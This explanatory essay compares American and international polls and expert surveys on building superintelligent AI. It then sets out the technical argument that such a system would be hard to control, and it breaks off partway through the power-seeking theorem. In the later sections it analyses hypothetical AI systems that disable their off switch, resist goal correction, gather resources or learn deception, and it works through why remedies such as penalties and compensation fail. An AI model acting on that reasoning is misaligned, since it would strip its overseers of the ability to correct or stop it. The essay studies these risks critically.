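# Public intuitions and expert arguments about building superintelligent AI

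## Superintelligence, and whose views are being compared

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, military planning and the design of better AI. No company has shown such a system to the public, but several say they intend to build one. Most people who hear the idea described want the companies to wait or stop, but experts are split.

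In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% said either that nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI" or that developers should first confirm they can make it safe and keep it under control. Expert opinion is less clear. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A slower pace was chosen by 35%, a faster one by 39% and the current one by 27%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field asked 111 experts when "we" should build highly capable AI, with "never" among the choices, and found little agreement within or between professions. Preferring a slower pace is a milder position than wanting a ban. Both expert surveys also predate much of what AI can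 now do.

Much of the public thinks nobody should build a machine they may be unable to control. Some researchers agree on technical grounds, arguing that systems become harder to control as they become more capable. Others think this fear is mistaken because they see the technology as a tool that engineers can correct or switch off. Some people accept that the danger is real but would build superintelligence anyway, because they expect large benefits or expect a rival to build it first.

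### What the words cover

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the nearer target, is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Survey designers define it differently. Field's questionnaire used the term only for AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is close to superintelligence. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which polled 59 people ahead of a specialist summit in February 2026, defined it as a system that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Several respondents said they gave later dates because this definition included manual jobs, such as those of barbers and builders. Bryson Gillette dropped the acronym and described "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI to respondents in a few lines each.

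Small changes in definition can change answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. One would expect similar dates, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much.

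An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. The second half of that definition is open to dispute. One respondent to the safety leaders' survey refused to count as an existential catastrophe a future in which human preferences still had a major influence after present-day humans had gone. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% and that of disempowerment well above it, but was unsure that disempowerment would be bad.

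"Catastrophe" is a weaker word, and its meaning varies between studies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a category that, according to *New paper*, an announcement of the study, could include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a large enough fraud could qualify even if nobody died. Experts in that study gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, which sounds far more alarming than most forecasts but includes less severe harms.

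Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the difficulty by saying that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". Although the idea is central to the debate, a third of Field's experts had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name.

By late 2026 AI has come much closer to meeting these definitions. The strongest systems can work towards a goal with little supervision. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. But their abilities are uneven, and no publicly known system beats the best humans in every area. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 both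 groups expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

The companies' ambitions are public. Grace and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic among the firms that aim to build general human-level or transformative AI, and Bryson Gillette told its respondents that Meta and OpenAI had stated an intention to go beyond human level. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) uses sharper language, describing the companies as openly "racing". The institute is a party to the dispute. It published the Bryson Gillette poll and runs a campaign to ban superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and has public support. Hardin (2026) announced the campaign in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

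### Who counts as an expert

The phrase "AI experts" lumps together at least five sorts of people, who know different things and have different reasons to care.

AI researchers publish or work on AI in general. They understand how the systems work but are not experts in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues note about their own respondents. Only about one in ten of those respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. AI safety researchers study the dangers and know the arguments best. Many of them entered the field because they already found those arguments convincing, which partly explains their alarm.

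Company leaders have seen systems that outsiders have not, and they stand to profit from them. Some still voice concern about the risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an estimate from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance of disaster. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

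Policy specialists work on laws, standards and institutions, so their knowledge is more relevant to how governments would respond to a danger than to whether the danger is real. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. They are disciplined about probabilities and have no particular stake in AI, but it is not known whether their skill at predicting events a year or two away extends to the year 2100.

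*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, is a monthly survey that collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so the groups can be compared directly. Most headlines rely on one group at a time, and the risk they report depends heavily on which group it is. The median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median safety leader at the 2026 summit gave a 25% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance to extinction from AI by the same date. A journalist could cite these sources to report that experts put the risk at one in four or at less than half a percent.

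Wording explains some of that spread, since disempowerment is an easier condition to meet than extinction, but not all of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned participants, all specialists, gave it a 20% chance, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. The organisers had recruited people who disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence of how common either view is, but it does show that informed people can disagree widely about the same question.

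Field's smaller survey found a similar pattern. He asked respondents how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The safety researchers' average should be treated with caution because it comes from roughly ten people at most, and the majority came through the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. Across the whole sample, he found two clusters of belief, that AI is a controllable tool and that it is an uncontrollable agent. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

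Lists of famous names are the least reliable guide to expert opinion. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts the chance of doom at 99% or more, while Field cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, as putting it at effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that many such estimates have no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on the speaker.

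### How surveys measure a view

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulties of opinion research to whom pollsters reach and what they ask.

For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so almost every adult has a known chance of selection. In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from a standing panel of this kind (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some people more than others, until the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in technology. Bryson Gillette, which recruited by text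 message and through a panel, says it selected everyone at random, but random selection from an opt-in panel still reaches only people who volunteered.

How much this matters depends on the question. AP-NORC and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), both using probability samples, found 64% and 63% saying that AI is moving too fast. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), using an opt-in panel, cites 71% for May. Some of this 7-to-8-point difference may come from wording, but all three polls show a majority.

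A poll's margin of error measures chance variation from sampling, but not errors caused by bad question wording or by people who never replied. Bryson Gillette's ±2.2 points matches the textbook formula for a simple random sample of 2,000. AP-NORC reports ±2.9 points despite a slightly larger sample, most likely because its figure accounts for weighting.

A closed question offers a fixed set of answers, while an open question leaves people to supply their own. Closed questions are easy to count, but they can suggest answers that respondents wouldn't have thought of. Grace and colleagues gave researchers a list of eleven worrying scenarios, and each one drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30% of them. Only 115 of the 1,345 people who saw the list used the space for adding another scenario. Any text before the question can also affect the answers. Before giving their opinion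 of superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette's respondents read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expect "enormous benefits" and that critics warn of "extreme risks". Most people have never considered the subject, so some description is hard to avoid, but their answers are reactions to that description.

Expert surveys have a different weakness: most of the people invited do not reply. Grace and colleagues heard from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they reached, and Field heard from about 10%. Low response rates can bias the results if worried or irritated researchers are keener to take part. Grace and colleagues offered $50, kept the invitation vague about the subject, and found no sign of a large bias when they checked. The safety leaders' survey lacked these safeguards. Its organisers say that the sample probably leans towards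 people who already take the risks seriously, and one critic complained that the summit's guests had been chosen partly for their agreement with a particular circle.

It also matters whether a question asks for an attitude (what someone wants or fears) or a forecast (how likely they think something is). The same person may want one thing and expect another. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 64% wanted superhuman AI never or only once it was safe, but 67% expected developers to build it. Researchers show a similar pattern, in that 68% of Grace and colleagues' respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Even professionals can be unclear about what kind of forecast they have collected. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected to how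 it handled a question that asked for a prediction about other people's judgements.

Then there is the matter of boiling many answers down to one number. Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe and answer, in per cent:

0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40, 80

These figures are invented. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers when they are listed in order, so it is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers, 161, divided by ten, or about 16%. A third summary of the same ten people's answers is that four in ten put the risk at 10% or higher. If the person who said 80% drops out, the median stays at 5% while the mean falls to 9%.

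In real surveys, the mean is higher than the median because a few people give very high answers and nobody can answer below zero. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median probability given for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. A year earlier the median had also been 5% but the mean had been 14%, so anyone following only the mean would have reported that researchers were becoming less worried.

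## The public's case against building what may not be controllable

Ron Theusch, a truck driver who lives in rural Minnesota, told reporters in autumn 2026 that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*. "I don't know where it's going to land," he said, adding that he could do nothing to control it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who complained that the government was letting AI companies "do whatever they want" and did not accept competition with China as an excuse.

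In April 2026 YouGov asked 1,184 American adults, who had agreed to chat with its AI interviewer, what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. One man wanted AI to remain a tool, so that "humans stay in control of outcomes". A woman over 55 said she believed in AI and had seen its uses in medicine, but she did not want Elon Musk or Sam Altman deciding how she should live. She said, "We, as society, need to determine that now." A younger woman asked for a global watchdog with no company involvement, because she did not trust the firms to set profit aside.

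One in five of these people raised what YouGov classed as long-term existential risk, which covers both AI escaping human control and its use as a weapon. This theme drew the most negative comments of the 13, though far more people (63%) mentioned AI's everyday usefulness. YouGov says the sample is not representative, and it presumably misses people who dislike AI too much to chat with one. The responses still show that some people bring up the danger without seeing it on a pollster's list.

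None of these people set out a full argument, but their remarks suggest a strong one. Nobody knows what goals a machine far more capable than its makers would have. If it had the wrong goals, it could anticipate people's attempts to stop it, because its makers would have built it to out-think people. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge and build a better one, but people who lost control to such a machine might never get a second attempt. And a few companies would be taking this risk on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it.

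Stuart Russell makes the same point in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where he calls it the gorilla problem. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide about forests, mines and hunting. They ended up in this position because people wanted the land and timber where they lived, not because people hated them. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their own future after creating something more intelligent than themselves.

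The comparison with gorillas is imperfect because people can design a machine and test it first, or decide not to build it, while gorillas had no such control over humans. Russell wants engineers to keep building AI, but to make machines that remain unsure what people want and therefore defer to them.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Labow reports that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll in late September 2026 said AI was developing too fast, while about a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say AI was developing too fast, but the parties largely agreed about control. According to Fortune, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing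 with China.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, offered people four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a Turkish news report on the poll, gives the sample as 1,202. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, had a similar headline result, that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

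Support for stopping looks higher when pollsters ask about it directly. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48% of over 2,000 adults in a Politico poll that September agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposed law that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules. More than two-thirds agreed with it, Common Dreams reported. People often accept a proposal they would not have picked from a list, so the Quinnipiac figures are probably a better guide to what they would choose. In those figures, about three-quarters want companies to slow down or stop, and fewer than a third want them to stop for now.

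Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That seems right, but the question does not measure how large they think the risk is. Because the wording is "could potentially", a person who put the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned.

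Politico came closer to asking for a probability. About two-thirds of its respondents saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were almost certain that it could, while 22% thought the risk was very small or non-existent.

Some of these answers express fears other than losing control. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Most people in the CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so many Americans evidently hold both fears. But the 73% must include some people whose main worry is what others will do with the technology, and an argument about uncontrollable machines addresses only part of their concern.

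Other polls address control more directly. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found in June 2026 that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. An off switch that always worked would greatly weaken the lay argument, because people could undo a mistake. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found in August that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to encourage innovation.

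The complaint that nobody asked the public goes along with deep distrust of AI companies. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in their leaders. When CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve, 78% said they wanted more power for themselves. Yet 71% said they were trying to advance science and medicine, so distrust of their motives has not led most people to deny the benefits. Landymore reports that only 26% saw AI leaders' warnings about human extinction as a marketing stunt.

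When all these September polls were taken, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive had called for the leading firms to slow down together. Quinnipiac's figures give some evidence that the public's concern was not just a temporary reaction to this news, since 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in September, compared with 55% in March.

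Roser's own comparison covers March to October 2026 and leaves out polls that rely on volunteers. It includes five surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, each with a random sample of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. The March Quinnipiac poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% said more good. Gallup asked about society in general and let people say that AI does equal amounts of each. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 52% chose that option, 39% said more harm and only 9% said more good.

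The five surveys were about AI in general, so they measure people's general attitudes toward AI rather than their views on building superintelligence. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026, although AI had become far more capable in between. Fear that AI could end humanity did rise between 2023 and 2026, but mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%.

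### How other countries differ

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Gallup polled 37 countries and found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), which covers 32 countries, groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as more nervous and less excited about AI than most. Americans were the most likely of all nationalities surveyed to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

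Greater familiarity with AI does not appear to make people less worried about it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Within the United States, Rutgers found that 48% of daily AI users were worried about it, compared with 50% of all Americans. In Gallup's American survey, the share who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% between 2024 and 2026, but attitudes became more negative in the last of those years, especially among adults under 30.

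Ipsos's analysts attribute American pessimism to distrust, particularly a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Differences in what people expect to gain may matter too. Only 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time at work, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries. People in a country with too few doctors or teachers may also expect more benefit from a capable machine than people who already have enough of both, though neither survey tests this.

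International surveys of this kind provide little evidence about attitudes to superintelligence. A person in a country that is hopeful about AI may be thinking of a translation app or a tutor for their children, and could still oppose building a machine that might escape control. There is much less evidence on that question from outside the United States, so the claim that the public wants to slow or stop development rests mainly on American polls.

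### The intuition as a decision

A little arithmetic shows how the lay argument works and what it depends on. Suppose a company could build a superintelligence today. Let p be the probability that people would be unable to control it and would suffer a disaster. If they can control it, they gain G, which stands for all the cures, wealth and knowledge that follow. If they cannot, they lose L. Not building it at all counts as zero. The expected value of building now, meaning the average result weighted by probability, is

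(1 − p)G − pL

This is above zero only when p is below the break-even point:

p* = G / (G + L)

If a disaster would be as bad as success would be good, then L = G and the break-even point is 50%. If the disaster would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good, then L = 100G and p* is 1/101, or about 1%. Someone who accepts the second ratio and puts the chance of disaster at 2% should refuse to build, even though they think success is 49 times as likely as failure.

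But most Americans want to slow development, and only a minority want to stop it, so the more relevant choice is between building now and building later. Let d be the loss from waiting, including deaths from diseases that the system would have cured sooner. Suppose that people learn during the delay whether they can control the system, and build it only if they can.

| | People can control it (probability 1 − p) | They cannot (probability p) |
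|---|---|---|
| Build now | G | −L |
| Wait, then build only if safe | G − d | −d |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

Waiting costs d in either case and avoids L in one of them. It therefore beats building now whenever d is less than pL.

The median AI researcher surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, although the question was not specifically about building a superintelligence now. If p = 5% and L = 100G, building now is worth 0.95G − 5G, or −4.05G, which is a large expected loss. Waiting is worth 0.95G − d, which is better than building now if d is below 5G, but worse than never building if d exceeds 0.95G.

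If L is only 10G, the break-even point is about 9%, so at p = 5% building now is a good bet, worth 0.45G. Waiting is still better as long as it loses less than half of G. A person can therefore believe that superintelligence would probably turn out well, and that building it now is better than never building it, and still have good reason to want a delay. This fits the large group of Americans who want AI companies to slow down but not stop.

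The calculation assumes that people would learn something by waiting. If tests during the delay would catch an uncontrollable system only one time in five, the largest acceptable loss from delay falls to a fifth of pL. In the last example, that lowers the limit from 0.5G to 0.1G. If the tests would catch nothing, the delay brings a loss and no benefit. The case for waiting therefore depends on what people do with the time, and a pause without safety research would be hard to justify on these grounds.

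It also assumes that others wait. If a rival builds the same system in the meantime, those who held back lose d and face the disaster anyway, so many people who accept the danger still oppose stopping alone.

A further assumption is that people can compare L with G. The ratio of 100 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. Some would say that extinction is so bad that no benefit could balance it, which makes L infinite and the break-even point zero. But the same rule would forbid many other activities that carry a tiny chance of ending humanity, from keeping nuclear weapons to studying dangerous viruses. Counting "never build" as zero is debatable too. If a superintelligence could prevent a plague or a nuclear war that would otherwise kill billions, never building one has a downside that the table leaves out.

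Adding up gains and losses also ignores who receives them. The owners of a successful company would get an outsized share of G, while everyone alive would share in L. A patient with a fatal illness might find any delay unbearable, while a healthy parent might readily accept ten years. The sum leaves out consent too. The woman who told YouGov that society should decide could accept every number in the table and still object to Musk or Altman taking the risk on her behalf.

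The probability p covers every way of losing control, so the argument does not depend on the machine being hostile. The system might pursue a badly chosen goal with great skill, or treat people much as people have treated gorillas, as animals living on land that could be put to other uses. Someone can object to building it without knowing how control would be lost, just as a passenger can refuse to board an untested aircraft without knowing which part would fail.

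But uncertainty alone does not make p large. Someone may have no idea what a superintelligence would want and still feel sure that engineers could switch it off, in which case p is tiny whatever its goals are. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If p were that low, building now would pass the test even with L = 100G. Waiting would still be better if the delay lost less than 0.38G, but the case for it would be much weaker than at 5%. The lay argument succeeds only if people are both ignorant of the machine's goals and seriously doubtful that anyone could correct or stop it once it was running.

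## The technical case that a superintelligence would be hard to control

The lay argument does not explain why people could not correct or stop a machine with the wrong goals. Computer scientists and philosophers have been offering explanations for almost two decades. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any advanced AI system would protect itself and gather resources, whatever its makers had built it to do. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) added that high intelligence does not guarantee good values, and he developed both ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the bleakest version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

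The argument has five premises:

1. Companies can build a superintelligence.
2. Their training methods shape how it behaves, but do not let them choose its goals or check them afterwards.
3. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
4. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to avoid shutdown, resist changes to its goals and gain resources.
5. A superintelligence would be so much more capable than people that they could not undo a mistake.

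If all five are true, people who build a superintelligence with today's methods should expect to lose control of it. The machine does not have to hate anyone, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. Future of Life Institute (2015) attributed the danger to systems that pursue one aim without common sense, "with no malevolence or even consciousness required".

### Whether companies can build one

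Human brains show that matter can think at a human level, and nobody has found a reason why that level should be the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, notes that in about five years AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. It also predicts that AI will take over AI research, which could cut the remaining time to superintelligence to months or a few years. The independent forecasts it cites for when AI will take over the research have median dates between 2028 and 2033.

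In Field's survey of experts, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Both answers are harder to defend now that AI systems are proving conjectures that had been open for decades. Even if superintelligence is a long way off, that makes controlling it a less urgent problem, but no easier. In Bryson Gillette's poll of the public, two-thirds of respondents expected developers to build superhuman AI.

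### Goals that nobody wrote down

A modern AI model contains hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the shortfall. It repeats this an enormous number of times. This procedure, called gradient descent, can produce very capable behaviour, but no engineer ever types in a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted", and they argue in *Resources for Chapter 2*, the online supplement to their book, that this makes AI unlike traditional software.

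Engineers cannot set the goal afterwards either. According to Scher and colleagues, researchers can sometimes find features of the weights that are associated with particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can say with certainty why a model made a given choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training.

Suppose engineers train a robot to guide visitors out of buildings. They reward it for reaching the exit, which is what they want. In every training building a green sign hangs over the exit, so going to the exit and going to the green sign earn the same reward. If the robot is then used in a building where the green sign hangs over a storeroom, it may lead everyone into the storeroom, still steering round chairs and waiting for slow walkers. In that case its skills have carried over to the new building, but it learned the wrong goal.

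Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from the problem of a badly worded instruction, because these engineers rewarded the right thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that AGI trained in the same way as today's models could learn undesirable goals that carry over to new situations, and could learn to deceive people if deception earned higher reward.

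Learning from human writing may give today's models human values along with human knowledge, but it does not guarantee this. Bostrom considered a related case in 2012. He thought that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives, but warned that the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. There is less reason to expect a language model to inherit human motives, because it learns to predict both cruel and kind writing and can do so without sharing the motives behind either. Further training then favours behaviour that its graders approve of. The resulting system may have something close to human decency, but engineers can judge this only by what it does, and they worry about situations in which nobody has yet seen it act.

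The lay worry that nobody knows what such a machine would want therefore applies to the machine's own engineers too.

### Intelligence and good values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He imagines a superintelligence whose only aim is to calculate the digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which works equally well for any end. For example, reversing one sign in a chess program can make it search for the move most likely to lose instead of the move most likely to win.

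Some philosophers believe there are moral facts, and that anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. If so, a superintelligence might work out what is right and do it. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral facts. His example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

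This reply relies partly on a narrow definition of intelligence. A superintelligence would presumably be good at moral philosophy too, and know what people consider right. But it would still have to care about doing what is right, and many intelligent people do things they know are wrong.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, as Bostrom says in a footnote. It does not show that a dangerous goal is likely. In 2012 he guessed that a superintelligence devoted to calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That looks less certain now that developers can train models to follow ordinary requests, including much of what users leave unsaid. The thesis therefore means we can't count on a clever enough machine to correct its own values, but any estimate of the danger has to be based on what training produces.

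### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Omohundro illustrated it with a chess-playing robot in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would have a reason to resist because it couldn't play chess while turned off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to his friends.

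A small calculation shows why a system's incentive to avoid being switched off hardly depends on its task. Suppose a system scores 1 for finishing its task and 0 for failing, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. It can disable the switch, but doing so lowers its score by 0.02.

Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90

Disable the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

A system that picks the action with the higher expected score will disable its off switch whenever doing so reduces its score by less than the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of finishing the task, which here is 0.10. This holds whether the task is making tea or curing malaria. The exceptions are unusual tasks, such as getting itself switched off.

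The result depends on how the designers keep score, and several changes reverse it.

| Change to the objective | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| A fine of 0.10 for disabling the switch | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Full score if someone switches it off | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| It assumes people switch it off only when finishing would do harm, worth −1 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

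Each of these changes has a weakness. The penalty for disabling the switch is too small if people become more likely to use the switch. At a 50% chance of shutdown, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.50 to the system and disabling it is worth 0.88, so the penalty fails when people most want to stop the system. The penalty must also cover every method of interference, including ones the designers never thought of.

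Compensating a system for being switched off works at any level above 0.8. But if doing the task takes effort worth 0.05, a system with full compensation scores 0.95 for finishing and 1 for being switched off, so it would gain by provoking someone to press the switch.

The last row is a simple version of Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should stay unsure what people want. The system leaves the switch alone because someone reaching for it is evidence that the task has gone wrong. This works only while the system trusts people's judgement. If it concluded that more than 60% of shutdowns were mistakes, disabling the switch would again give the higher score. A superintelligence might have good reason to think that people often make mistakes.

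Designers could also reward only what a system does in the next few seconds, so that a later shutdown would not reduce its reward. But companies want AI that can carry out long projects, and MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. All these remedies are also changes to a written objective, but engineers do not write the objective that a trained model ends up with.

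The same reasoning applies to correcting the system's goals. Omohundro imagines a book-loving system that an arsonist could persuade to burn books. That change would be a disaster by the standard of its present goal, so the system has reason to prevent it, and the same reason to prevent its own engineers from correcting a goal they regret. Bostrom considers keeping its goals unchanged a more basic aim than survival, since software can copy itself and any copy with the same goal could pursue it. He allows for exceptions, such as a system that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

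Giving a superintelligence a modest goal does not necessarily make it easier to control. In Bostrom's example, a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips makes them, counts them, and then counts them again. Each check makes it slightly more certain that it has met its goal, so if it can get more resources without giving anything up, it has a reason to keep acquiring them. He expects less of this acquisition from a system that cannot expand easily or that faces rivals of similar power. His most alarming conclusions are about a machine without serious competitors.

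Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the game. The program searches through board positions, and pulling out a plug is not a board position, so more computing power would only make it better at chess. This is true of chess programs, but companies now sell AI agents that use computers, write software and browse the web, and the actions open to such an agent can include changing the machines that control it.

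Most Americans want a guaranteed off switch, but if instrumental convergence is right, a capable system would treat the switch as an obstacle to its goals unless its developers had first got those goals right.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this reasoning into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, the world is a finite set of states, and a system moves between them by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number of points. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as many points as possible.

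A hypothetical system is at a fork. The left path leads to a single state, "off", which it can never leave. The right path leads to a room with three states, A, B and C, and the system can settle in any one of them. There are 24 ways to distribute scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 among the four states, and "off" gets the 4 in only 6 of them. In the other 18, a system that maximises its long-run average score goes right.

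The proof uses this symmetry. If a reward function makes "off" the best state, swapping the points for "off" and A gives a reward function that makes A the best. Reward functions that favour "off" therefore cannot outnumber those that favour the room, and the room is also favoured by those that make B or C the best. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the best score a system could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2 and the room has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the best of three such numbers.

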